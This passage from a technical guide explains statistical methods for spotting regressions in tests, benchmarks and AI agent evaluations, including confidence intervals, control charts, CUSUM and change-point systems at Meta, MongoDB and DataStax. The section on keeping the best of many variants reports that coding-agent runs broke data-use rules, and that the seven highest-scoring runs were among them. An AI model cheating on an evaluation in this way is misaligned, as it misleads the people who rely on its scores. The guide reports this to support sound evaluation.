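The test then needs an owner, who has to find out whether the fault is in the test or the product. GitHub's system assigns the owner automatically. The quarantine also needs an expiry date, when the owner must repair the test, replace it or justify an extension. Without one, quarantined tests can pile up unnoticed. Firefox's test dashboard shows part of this problem by tracking the percentage of tests skipped.

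A quarantined test should keep running on every change, even though its failures no longer block anything. Suppose the shop quarantines its checkout test, which runs 50 times a day and has a 2% flake rate, so it should fail about once a day. An alert for five or more failures in a day would go off by chance about once every ten months, if the failures are independent. If a new fault raises the failure rate to 20%, the alert has a 98% chance of going off on the first day. Such an alert can catch intermittent faults that automatic retries would let through.

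The owner should also get an alert when the error message changes. A single failure with a new and specific message can justify a diagnosis, even if the failure rate is normal.

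## Comparing noisy scores before and after a change

Unlike the shop's failed checkout test, its slower benchmark gives a number rather than a pass or a fail. The agent can learn little from a rise from 100 to 104 milliseconds until it knows how much the readings vary by chance.

### Intervals and detectable differences

Suppose the agent benchmarks each version ten times. The old version averages 100 ms and the new one 104 ms, and the readings of each version have a standard deviation σ of 5 ms. An average varies less than a single reading. Its *standard error*, the standard deviation it would have if the agent repeated the whole experiment many times, is σ/√*n* for *n* runs, or 1.6 ms here. The difference between two averages contains the errors of both, so its standard error is larger:

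SE = σ × √(2/*n*) = 5 × √(2/10) ≈ 2.2 ms

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of experiments. For a difference between two averages, it extends about two standard errors either side of the measured difference. With ten runs per version, the multiplier is 2.1 because the agent has to estimate σ from the data, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The interval for the slowdown is therefore 4 ± 4.7 ms, or −0.7 to 8.7 ms. With 25 runs per version and the same averages, it would be 1.2 to 6.8 ms, which excludes zero, so the slowdown would be *statistically significant* at the 5% level.

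The agent can work out in advance how small a difference it is likely to notice. With a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, the *smallest detectable difference* is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 6.3 ms for ten runs per version and 4 ms for 25. Turned around, the formula gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference *d*:

*n* ≈ 16 × σ²/*d*²

Detecting a slowdown of 1 ms would take about 400 runs of each version.

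### Significant and large enough to matter

Four extra milliseconds would cost the shop $40. If the cost is proportional to the delay, 2 ms would cost $20, the same as a diagnosis, so a slowdown below 2 ms isn't worth diagnosing even if the agent is sure of it. An interval can then support several conclusions:

| Runs per version | 95% interval for the slowdown | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.7 to 8.7 ms | Could be harmless or costly |
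| 25 | 1.2 to 6.8 ms | Slower, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 85 | 2.5 to 5.5 ms | Slower by enough to matter |
| 190 | −1.0 to 1.0 ms | No slowdown that matters |
| 2,100 | 0.2 to 0.8 ms | Slower, but by too little to matter |

To conclude that its edit is harmless, the agent needs an interval that lies entirely below 2 ms. Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no regression is a common mistake. If the true slowdown is 4 ms, ten runs per version will produce an interval that includes zero about 60% of the time, so an agent that merges whenever the difference isn't significant would miss most such slowdowns, and even more with fewer runs.

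For this signal, the agent can start a diagnosis once it believes that a slowdown of more than 2 ms is more likely than not, even if part of the interval falls below 2 ms.

### Less noise before more runs

The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ, so halving the noise cuts that number by three quarters. The agent should first look for ways to reduce the noise.

As with baseline runs of a test, the agent should interleave runs of the old and new versions so that a busy network affects both. It should also vary which version goes first, because the first run may load data into memory that the second can reuse.

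Interleaving also lets the agent pair each old reading with the new reading taken next to it and analyse the differences within pairs. Suppose the 5 ms standard deviation combines 4 ms from the machine's changing load, which affects both readings in a pair equally, and 3 ms from everything else (4² + 3² = 5²). The load cancels within each pair, so the differences have a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 ms. Ten pairs then give an interval of about 1.0 to 7.0 ms, nearly as narrow as the one from 25 unpaired runs per version.

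Pairing by input works the same way. A basket with fifty items takes longer to check out than a basket with one, so both versions should process the same baskets. The agent then has to count its pairs correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes comparing two configurations on five tasks, with three repeats of each.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* averages the three repeats of each task, because they are not independent pairs, and compares the resulting five pairs of scores. The difference was 2.41 standard errors, below the threshold of 2.78 for five pairs. Treating the repeats as fifteen pairs would have lowered the threshold to 2.14 and made the evidence look stronger than it was.

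The agent can also measure a smaller part of the program. If date parsing normally takes 1 ms of the 100, and the new parser causes the whole slowdown, then parsing now takes 5 ms, which a few timings of that function alone will show. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow et al., 2025) gives an example from Meta. A 0.005% rise in a service's total processor use is almost invisible, but if it comes from a function that accounts for 0.1% of the total, that function's use has risen by 5%. Narrow measurements can also mislead. Moving code from one function to another makes the second look slower, and timing only the parser would miss an edit that slows the shop by filling its memory.

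### ServiceLab

Meta uses several of these methods in ServiceLab, a system that tests code changes for slowdowns before release. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports on seven years of its use. Its largest user is FrontFaaS, a platform that runs on more than half a million machines. A 0.01% rise in processor use there would take up more than 50 machines, so ServiceLab raises an alarm at that level.

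In each trial, ServiceLab runs the old and new versions on separate machines, waits for both to warm up, and sends them the same recorded user requests at the same time. A trial takes over an hour on average, so ServiceLab runs trials in parallel, by default 25 for each FrontFaaS change it tests.

Parallel trials need machines that perform alike, but Meta's cloud contains more than 10,000 hardware models. Chow and colleagues found that server type, processor architecture and kernel version together explained 87% of the variation in a processor benchmark, while a near-complete description of the hardware explained only 89%. For real applications, the datacentre region also mattered, as did a feature that temporarily speeds up the processor. ServiceLab therefore uses machines that match on those three factors and region, and turns the feature off. Typical variation across matched machines was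 5.7%, about the same as the 5.9% on a single machine, although the most extreme cases were worse across machines.

ServiceLab also runs *A/A tests*, which compare two runs of the same code, so any difference they detect is a false alarm. To measure how often it misses real slowdowns, it adds an artificial slowdown to one of the two runs. It can then choose the statistical method that works best for each service and metric. No method was best everywhere, and more than half of the services that used this automatic choice switched methods at least once in 90 days.

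ServiceLab flagged 5,560 FrontFaaS changes as regressions. Developers accepted 57% of these alarms as real, including slowdowns they had expected, and called 15% false. They gave no clear answer on the rest. Chow and colleagues estimate that 21% of all the alarms were false, assuming the unresolved ones were false at the same rate as the others. If all the unresolved alarms were false, the share would be 43%. Monitoring of the live system later found 2,038 regressions that ServiceLab had missed, a miss rate of about 32%. The true rate may be higher, because this count leaves out regressions that nobody traced to a change.

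These results are good given that the median confirmed regression was only 0.14%. Alarms were rare enough that a developer who made one change a day would see a false one about every 20 years, so people are likely to take them seriously.

The most common kind of miss occurs when a new feature handles requests that were not in the recording, and more trials would not have prevented it. One such change increased the capacity that an advertising service needed by 0.62%. Wang and colleagues report that repeated trials are usually too expensive when Meta trains machine-learning models, so the company saves them for changes that its monitoring system, FBDetect, has already flagged.

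### Randomness in AI evaluations

An AI agent's score on a benchmark can vary a lot between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a real issue from a software project. They tested three models, each at two temperatures and with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

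The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of an unchanged agent will differ by two points or more about a third of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model wrote the same 93 tokens (fragments of text) and then chose slightly different words for its next step. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

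Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that when scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Running each of two versions nine times on SWE-bench Verified takes 9,000 attempts.

### What a two-point drop can show

Suppose a team changes a coding agent's instructions, runs each version once on the same 500 tasks, and sees the score drop from 70% to 68%. The standard error of a score *p* on *N* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), or about 2 points here. If the two versions had attempted different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points. The 95% interval would run from a drop of 7.7 points to a gain of 3.7, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 8 points.

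Pairing scores by task narrows the interval. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes *prediction noise*, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which arises because the benchmark contains only a sample of possible questions. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so pairing removes much of the data noise. Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. For the 2-point drop, that gives an interval from a 6-point drop to a 2-point gain, and the smallest detectable difference is still nearly 6 points.

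The exact paired interval depends on how many tasks changed their result. If only the old version solved *b* tasks and only the new one solved *c*, then

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*

The same 2-point drop, a net loss of ten tasks, can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence:

| Solved only by the old version | Solved only by the new version | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|
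| 58 | 48 | −2.0 to 6.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | −0.1 to 4.1 points |
| 14 | 4 | 0.3 to 3.7 points |

For AI agents, a single run of each version will usually look like the 58 and 48, because a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs implies that even two runs of an unchanged agent disagree on about 110 of 500 tasks.

Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise. With nine runs of each version, the standard error from prediction noise alone is 0.7 points, and the interval for a 2-point drop is 0.6 to 3.4 points. In an example from Wang, two models in training differed by 1.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging each model's results over five successive checkpoints (saved versions) raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

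The interval of 0.6 to 3.4 applies only to these 500 tasks. Whether the agent would also do worse on other tasks is less certain, because averaging does not reduce the data noise. Wang argues that most evaluations are meant to measure ability beyond their specific tasks, so they should include both kinds of noise. An agent looking for regressions can often leave out the data noise, since a real drop on the 500 tasks is reason enough to look for its cause.

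Scores on smaller benchmarks vary even more by chance. Epoch AI, a research group, tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question test, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant.

### Differences that averaging leaves in place

Repeated runs don't help if the two versions ran under different conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a command line. Anthropic kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, from a strict limit at each task's recommended level to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

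This had two causes. Under the strict limit, a brief rise in memory use could kill a task, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. At three times the recommended resources, that error rate fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6. The benchmark had become easier because agents could install large packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory.

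The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

An agent should rerun the old version under the current settings instead of comparing a new score with one from last month. It should also count infrastructure errors separately from wrong answers. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same models, it scored failed requests as wrong answers, and some companies' scores fell substantially because they limited the number of requests.

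Averaging also doesn't remove errors caused by faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. Some of their tests require details that the instructions never mention, while others let incomplete solutions pass. A new version whose solutions use a different but equally good design could lose points on such tasks in every run. Before diagnosing a drop, the agent should read a few of the tasks that the new version no longer solves.

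### Many metrics and many looks

Suppose the shop's agent checks 20 metrics after each edit, such as memory use and the response time of each page, and tests each at the 5% level. If the metrics are independent and the edit is harmless, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Chow and colleagues mention one Meta service that checks 65 metrics and another that checks 68. If each metric is tested at the 5% level, 65 independent metrics would produce at least one false alarm for 96% of harmless changes. Related metrics often move together, which lowers this rate.

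The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of metrics, so each of the 20 has to pass a test at the 0.25% level. The slightly less strict Holm–Bonferroni method ranks the metrics by *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't small enough. *SciLENS* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that gather scientific evidence, uses this method for comparisons across six benchmarks.

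A stricter significance level makes the agent miss more real regressions. At the 0.25% level, it needs almost twice as many runs to detect the same difference as at the 5% level. It can often do better by testing all 20 metrics at the 5% level and then retesting only those that fail. For a harmless edit, the probability that at least one metric fails both tests is about 5%, provided the second test uses only new data.

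This calculation assumes that each metric's false alarm rate is 5%. In Meta's A/A tests of 6,783 metrics, the median metric had a false alarm rate of 0.6%, but for one metric in ten it was 40% or more. The shop's agent could learn which metrics to fix or ignore by running a few A/A tests of its own.

Testing one metric again after every new run also raises too many false alarms. An agent that stops as soon as a slowdown is no longer significant misses real regressions. The agent should choose the number of runs in advance or use a sequential method.

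### Regression to the mean

An agent usually investigates a score because it is unusually bad, and unusually bad scores tend to be partly the result of bad luck. The next score will therefore probably be closer to normal, even if the agent changes nothing. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, which is unrelated to regressions in software.

Suppose edits to a coding agent shift its true score by a standard deviation of 1 point, and a single run adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. After an edit, the score comes out 3 points below a well-established average. If both follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate of the real drop is

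3 × 1²/(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 0.9 points

The next run will then be about 2.1 points better on average, even if nobody changes anything. An agent that adjusts the instructions between the two runs will probably conclude that its adjustment worked. To avoid this, it should test the adjustment with new runs of both versions and exclude the bad score that prompted it.

### Keeping the best of many variants

Good luck can create a false regression too. Suppose a team writes ten versions of an agent's instructions, all equally good, and scores each once. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will average about 2.3 points above the true level. If the team adopts that version and keeps its score as the baseline, the next run will probably look like a regression. The team should score the chosen version again and use only the new scores as the baseline.

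Nguyen (2026) followed this procedure in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* to test three changes to a small coding agent. In the first round of tests, each change scored between 1.0 and 6.2 points higher than the unchanged agent. On new tasks, two of them scored slightly lower than the unchanged agent (by 0.35 and 0.39 points), and the third scored 4.1 points higher. The third result also fell short of the standard Nguyen had set in advance, but it was close enough that the gain may well be real.

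Nguyen also ran the unchanged agent eight times on 128 tasks. It failed 83 of them in every run and solved 10 in every run, so all the variation came from the other 35. An agent looking only for regressions could save about two thirds of its runs by skipping the 83, because a change can't make the agent worse at tasks it never solves.

Keeping the best result makes sense when the result is a finished product. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that trains a model to predict flight delays. They measured the model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran each of six combinations of agent and language model 52 times. The typical standard deviation in AUC within a combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst averages. Comparisons based on three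 runs favoured the weaker combination 28–44% of the time.

Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median AUC by 0.0081 on a million flights that the agents had never seen. Retraining the finished program's model changed the AUC by only about 0.0002 in the runs that the researchers checked. The agent that wrote the program is no better than before, so its next attempt will probably score lower than the one that was kept.

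Picking the highest score can also reward cheating. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven highest-scoring runs, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected such runs before choosing the best. Even the models from legitimate runs kept only about a third of their improvement over the original program when tested on flights from the following year.

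## Watching a signal over time

A before-and-after comparison works when the agent has a particular change to test. But the shop can also slow down when nobody has edited anything, for example because a disk is filling up or the payment provider is having problems. The agent then has only a series of readings and must decide whether the latest ones are normal for that series.

### Building a control chart

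Shewhart's control chart compares each new reading with limits calculated from the system's own past. The agent first collects a baseline, a set of readings from a period when the system seemed stable. Suppose the shop's average response times on eleven ordinary days, in milliseconds, were

101, 105, 98, 94, 100, 104, 106, 99, 95, 96, 102

The mean is 100. The agent then calculates the *moving ranges*, which are the differences between neighbouring readings, ignoring the sign: 4, 7, 4, 6, 4, 2, 7, 4, 1 and 6. Their average is 4.5. The *control limits*, the bounds within which a stable system should vary, are

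mean ± 2.66 × average moving range = 100 ± 2.66 × 4.5, or about 88 and 112

The 2.66 is 3 divided by 1.128. If readings are independent and normally distributed, consecutive readings differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average. The average moving range of 4.5 ms therefore implies a standard deviation σ of about 4 ms, and the limits are three standard deviations from the mean. NIST's *Individuals Control Charts*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook, gives this method for signals that produce one value at a time.

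The agent then keeps the limits fixed and adds new readings to the chart. It looks for a cause if a day averages 115 ms but does nothing if a day averages 107 ms, because adjusting the servers in response to ordinary variation would be tampering. With only eleven readings, the estimate of σ could easily be 30% too high or too low, so the agent should recalculate the limits once it has twenty or thirty readings from the same stable period.

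Control limits describe how a system normally behaves, which may not be good enough. For example, a shop's checkout that always loses 2% of orders would stay within its limits, even if the shop needs it to lose fewer.

### False alarms and delay

A stable system produces a reading outside three-sigma limits about once in 370 readings. This average number of readings before an alarm is called the *average run length*. For one daily metric, that is about one false alarm a year. An agent watching a thousand daily metrics would get about 2.7 false alarms a day, and diagnosing them at $20 each would cost nearly $20,000 a year.

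The limits are also slow to reveal small changes. If the shop becomes 4 ms (one standard deviation) slower and stays that way, each reading has only a 2.3% chance of falling outside the limits. The average wait for an alarm is 44 readings, and one wait in ten is longer than 100. Narrowing the limits to two standard deviations cuts the average wait to about six readings, but false alarms then come once in 22 readings instead of once in 370.

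Another way to find small shifts is to look for patterns inside the limits. Western Electric, which made telephone equipment, published a set of such *run rules* in 1956. As *Control Rule Sets.Western Electric Property*, a page of software documentation, lists them, an alarm goes off if

- one reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean,
- two of three consecutive readings are more than two standard deviations away on the same side,
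- four of five are more than one standard deviation away on the same side, or
- eight in a row are on the same side of the mean.

Analyse-it's *shewhart control chart rules* reports, however, that adding three such patterns to the basic limits raises the false alarm rate to one in about 92 readings. An agent that checks a thousand metrics once a day would get about eleven false alarms daily. The agent should choose its rules before looking at the chart, because almost any series contains some pattern that looks odd afterwards. The page also advises against using these patterns on counts, such as the number of test failures per day, because they don't follow the bell curve closely enough.

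### Adding up small deviations

A control chart with only the basic limits judges each reading separately, so it ignores the evidence from a long series of slightly high ones. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up that evidence. For detecting increases, the formula is

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + (*x*ₙ − μ) − *k*)

where *x*ₙ is the new reading, μ is the baseline mean and *k* is an allowance for noise. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit *h*. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the shift the user wants to detect. To detect a 4 ms slowdown, the agent sets *k* to 2 ms, and it might set *h* to five standard deviations, or 20 ms. Each reading then adds its excess over 102 ms.

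Suppose the slowdown begins on day 12:

| Day | Reading (ms) | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 103 | +1 | 1 |
| 13 | 108 | +6 | 7 |
| 14 | 100 | −2 | 5 |
| 15 | 106 | +4 | 9 |
| 16 | 103 | +1 | 10 |
| 17 | 99 | −3 | 7 |
| 18 | 109 | +7 | 14 |
| 19 | 104 | +2 | 16 |
| 20 | 107 | +5 | 21 |

The alarm goes off on day 20. No reading has come near the upper limit of 112, and none of the four run rules has triggered.

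On a stable system, each reading lowers the sum by 2 ms on average, and the reset at zero prevents a long good period from hiding a later problem. After the slowdown, each reading raises the sum by 2 ms on average, so it takes about ten readings to reach 20 ms. Bourazas estimates that the problem began at the first reading after the sum was last at zero. In the example that is day 12, so the agent should look for something that changed around then.

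JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* compares this kind of CUSUM with three-sigma limits. The table adds two-sigma limits and a large shift:

| Average readings before an alarm | Stable system | Shift of 0.5σ | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sigma limits | 22 | 14 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Three-sigma limits | 370 | 155 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM (*k* = 0.5σ, *h* = 5σ) | 465 | 38 | 10 | 2.6 |

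The CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than three-sigma limits and detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast. Three-sigma limits detect a sudden large shift slightly faster, so people often use both.

The CUSUM is closely related to Wald's sequential test. When the evidence for a fault falls low enough, Wald's test ends with the result "noise", whereas the CUSUM resets to zero and monitoring continues. According to Bourazas, the CUSUM detects a shift of the size it is tuned for at least as quickly as any other chart with the same false alarm rate.

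The same idea works for tests that pass or fail. After each run, the agent adds the logarithm of Wald's likelihood ratio to a running sum, and resets the sum to zero if it goes negative. Suppose the shop's quarantined checkout test has a 2% flake rate, and the agent is watching for a rise to 20%. A failure adds ln(0.20/0.02), or about 2.3, and a pass subtracts about 0.2. With an alarm limit of 8, false alarms come at least *e*⁸, or about 3,000, runs apart on average, which is two months at 50 runs a day. A real rise to 20% would set off the alarm after roughly 30 runs.

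### Baselines that mislead

These figures hold only if the baseline came from a sound system. Suppose the agent builds its chart from twenty readings, but a fault halfway through raised the response time from about 100 ms to 112. The mean is then 106. The average moving range rises only slightly, to 4.9, because only one of the nineteen differences spans the jump. The limits are 93 and 119, so a reading of 112 looks normal. The agent can catch this by applying the run rules to the baseline, which has ten low readings followed by ten high ones.

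A fault that starts later can also become part of the baseline. Many monitoring tools keep recalculating their limits from recent data, such as the last 30 days. If the shop becomes 4 ms slower, the mean will have risen to 104 ms a month later, and the alarms will stop even though nobody has fixed the fault.

Slow drift is even harder to see this way. If the response time rises by 0.2 ms a day, a 30-day average lags about 3 ms behind the current value. That is less than one standard deviation, so a reading exceeds three-sigma limits only about once in 75 days, and each alarm looks like noise. After a year, the shop is 73 ms slower. To catch drift, the agent can also compare each reading with a fixed reference, such as the last release. It should move the reference only after someone has explained and accepted a change, such as a move to cheaper servers.

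If Saturdays are busy and 15 ms slower than other days, a chart based on weekdays will raise an alarm almost every Saturday. If the baseline includes Saturdays, two of every seven moving ranges are about 15 ms. This widens the limits to roughly 82 and 122 ms, so a weekday slowdown of 15 ms could go unnoticed. The agent should compare Saturdays with Saturdays, or subtract the usual weekly pattern before charting.

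**Autocorrelation.** Response times on neighbouring days are often similar because the same conditions persist. This makes the moving ranges smaller, so limits calculated from them are too narrow. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings, the nominal three-sigma limits are at 2.1 standard deviations, and a stable system exceeds them about once in 29 readings. In an example from Bourazas, the same correlation reduces the CUSUM's average time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38.

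The usual remedy for correlated readings is to predict each reading from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors, but this makes real regressions harder to see. If the correlation between consecutive readings is 0.5, a lasting 4 ms slowdown adds 4 ms to the first error but only 2 ms to each later one, because the predictions then include half of the slowdown.

### Change points at MongoDB

A control chart needs a baseline that someone has checked, and checking baselines for thousands of benchmarks takes a lot of work. Change-point detection instead searches a whole series for *change points*, moments when the distribution behind the readings shifted. It can use the readings after a possible change as well as those before it.

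*The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how the database company MongoDB adopted this method after two others had failed. At first, a person looked through graphs of benchmark results, but there were too many for anyone to concentrate on. MongoDB then built a system that raised an alarm if a result differed by more than 10% from the previous run, the run a week earlier or the last stable release. No single threshold suited every benchmark, because some varied by 20% on their own while others had real regressions of much less than 10%. In five months the system created 2,393 tickets, of which 24 led to something useful.

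MongoDB replaced the thresholds with an algorithm called *E-divisive means*. For every place where the series could be split, it compares the readings on opposite sides with those on the same side. If *A* is the average difference between readings on opposite sides, *B* the average difference between pairs on the left and *D* the average difference between pairs on the right, the score for *m* readings on one side and *n* on the other is

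*Q* = (*m* × *n*)/(*m* + *n*) × (2*A* − *B* − *D*)

Suppose six daily readings from the shop are 100, 102, 101, 106, 108 and 107. Splitting them in the middle gives *A* = 6 and *B* = *D* = 1.33, so *Q* = 1.5 × 9.33 = 14. The other four splits score between 3.2 and 8.4, so the middle is the best candidate for a change point.

The algorithm then checks whether a score of 14 could be due to chance. It shuffles the readings many times and counts how often the best split of the shuffled series scores at least as high. For these six readings, that happens in 10% of all possible orders, so the evidence is too weak even though the jump looks obvious. If a change point passes the check, the algorithm searches the parts on either side in the same way, and stops when it finds no more change points.

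In a trial, the algorithm found every regression that MongoDB was already tracking. Daly and colleagues also looked at ten change points with no existing ticket. Two were clear changes that the company had missed, four were noise and four were uncertain, so between 40% and 80% were false alarms. Over three months of regular use in 2019, the system found 12,321 change points in 178 commits. Of those commits, 126 matched a total of 79 different tickets.

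That is about two commits to review per ticket, compared with 100 automatic tickets for each useful one before. The two ratios count different things because MongoDB now groups all change points from the same commit. Without the grouping, there would be 156 change points per ticket. Much of the improvement in the Build Baron's workload must therefore come from grouping alarms with a common cause, though the algorithm also finds smaller regressions than the thresholds did.

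Change-point detection is slow because it needs several readings after a change. MongoDB required at least three and usually got an alert five or six days after the commit. The factor (*m* × *n*)/(*m* + *n*) adds to the delay by favouring splits near the middle. In a series of 100 readings, it is 25 for a split in the middle but 2.9 for a split three readings from the end. For the same reason, the algorithm can miss a regression that someone fixes soon afterwards.

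It also mistakes persistent noise, such as a slow week at the cloud provider, for regressions. MongoDB therefore runs *canary tests*, which measure the test machines instead of the database. If a canary's result changes, the Build Baron distrusts the other results from that run and reruns the tests.

Chen, Hu and Yu (2022), in *Characterizing and Triaging Change Points*, found that MongoDB's staff had marked only 44% of such change points as true. The size of a change hardly helped separate true ones from false ones, but the number of build failures linked to it did. A classifier using 31 features ranked a true change point above a false one 98.5% of the time. That result may be too optimistic, because people may have linked some failures only after deciding that a change was real, and because the researchers split the data at random instead of by date.

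### Hunter and Otava

DataStax, which sells database software based on Apache Cassandra, built a more sensitive version of MongoDB's method and released it as Hunter. Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues (2023) found in *Hunter* that the random shuffles made the original algorithm unreliable. In 100 runs on one of MongoDB's series, it found four change points 43 times, three 50 times and none 7 times. In a series from DataStax, it detected a quickly reverted regression in only 15 of 30 runs.

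Hunter replaces the shuffles with Student's t-test, a standard formula for comparing two averages, so it gives the same answer every time. It also splits long series into overlapping windows so that short-lived regressions stand out more. DataStax usually gets an alert within one or two days.

The t-test is much more sensitive on short series. For the shop's six readings, it gives a p-value of about 0.2%, compared with 10% for the shuffles. But the test assumes the split was chosen in advance, and the algorithm actually chose it because the difference was largest there. Hunter's p-values are therefore too low, and some of the additional change points it finds are probably noise. A filter can remove changes smaller than 5%, but it also hides real changes of that size.

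Fleming and colleagues tested Hunter by adding network delays to a running Cassandra benchmark at chosen times, so they knew when the real changes happened. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reported change points that are real with the share of real change points that are found. A perfect score is 1. Hunter scored between 0.26 and 0.93 across nine scenarios, while two other well-known methods, PELT and DYNP, scored at most 0.25 and 0.44. The researchers don't report how they set the sensitivity of PELT and DYNP, which can greatly affect the results of both methods.

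Hunter did best on series with four change points. On series with one, which most resemble an ordinary regression, it scored only 0.26 to 0.47. The readings came from single benchmark runs, one per second, so the test may not predict how well Hunter works on nightly builds.

At one team, Hunter raised about three alarms a month for a benchmark, all of them false, because the team's own hardware was unstable. Moving the benchmark to the cloud reduced the noise and ended the false alarms, which helped more than any adjustment to the algorithm could have.

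DataStax gave Hunter to the Apache Software Foundation in 2024, and it is now called Apache Otava. *8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava* (2025) explains that the shuffles had been so erratic because practical versions used only 100 of them, so a single shuffle could decide whether a change counted as significant. When a new reading arrives, Otava recalculates only the last window or two. It is now 18,000 to 300,000 times faster than the first version, so an agent can check every result as it comes in.

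The paper measures speed rather than accuracy, but its benchmark also shows how much the number of change points found depends on the significance level. In the same 365 readings, Otava found 6 at a level of 0.1%, 9 at 1%, 31 at 10% and 47 at 20%.

### FBDetect

Meta watches far more signals than either company. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its monitoring system, which follows about 800,000 series from hundreds of services. With three-sigma limits, checking one new reading from each series would raise more than 2,000 false alarms. To find tiny increases in processor use, FBDetect measures individual functions by regularly recording which ones are running. If a function appears in 8 of 100 samples, it accounts for 8% of the service's processor time.

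FBDetect starts with ordinary change-point detection and then applies a series of filters. The published ratios give these approximate numbers for sudden changes on FrontFaaS in one month:

| After this step | Alarms left |
|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 3,960,000 |
| Removing changes that went away | 10,800 |
| Removing seasonal patterns | 8,500 |
| Removing changes that are too small | 5,100 |
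| Merging repeats from overlapping periods | 4,600 |
| Grouping similar alarms | 1,120 |
| Removing costs that only moved | 650 |
| Grouping across metrics and periods | 210 |

The filter for changes that went away removes 99.7% of the alarms, and Yoon and colleagues count all of these as false. Nobody could check nearly four million alarms by hand, so the count is accurate only if the filter is right. The count is plausible, however, because a failed server, a traffic spike or a software rollout can shift a metric for seconds or hours.

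**Waiting for recovery.** FBDetect divides each series into three periods to recognise such temporary changes. For the smallest regressions on FrontFaaS, it compares the latest four hours with ten days of history, then uses six more hours to see whether the change persists. It skips the extra wait for regressions of 3% or more. The shop's agent could likewise wait six hours to confirm a 4 ms slowdown but skip the wait for a broken checkout.

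Meta needed three attempts to make this filter work. The first version looked for a later improvement that cancelled out the regression, but a brief dip after a real regression could cause it to dismiss that regression. The second checked whether the metric was falling back to its historical level, but an old spike in the history made a new regression look normal, much as a faulty baseline would on a control chart.

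The current version divides the range of values into twenty bands and ignores any band that contains less than 3% of the readings, so a short spike no longer counts as normal. It reports a change if most of the new readings fall outside the usual bands, unless they are lower than before. Otherwise, it reports an increase only if the increase is large by historical standards, persists and is still there at the end.

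Measuring each function separately can make code moved between functions look like a regression. FBDetect filters out these *cost shifts* by checking the total for a wider group of code, such as the function's callers, other functions in its class, or functions changed in the same commit. If the total hardly changed, it drops the alarm. It doesn't use groups whose totals are so large that their normal variation would hide the regression. Across Meta's workloads, cost shifts made up 34% of the function-level alarms that reached this filter.

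One slow function also makes every function that calls it look slower, so one regression can set off several alarms. FBDetect first groups alarms quickly, using features such as similar names and the recent code changes that could have caused them. It then compares the remaining alarms in pairs, which takes longer but can connect, say, higher processor use with lower throughput. Developers see one representative alarm from each group.

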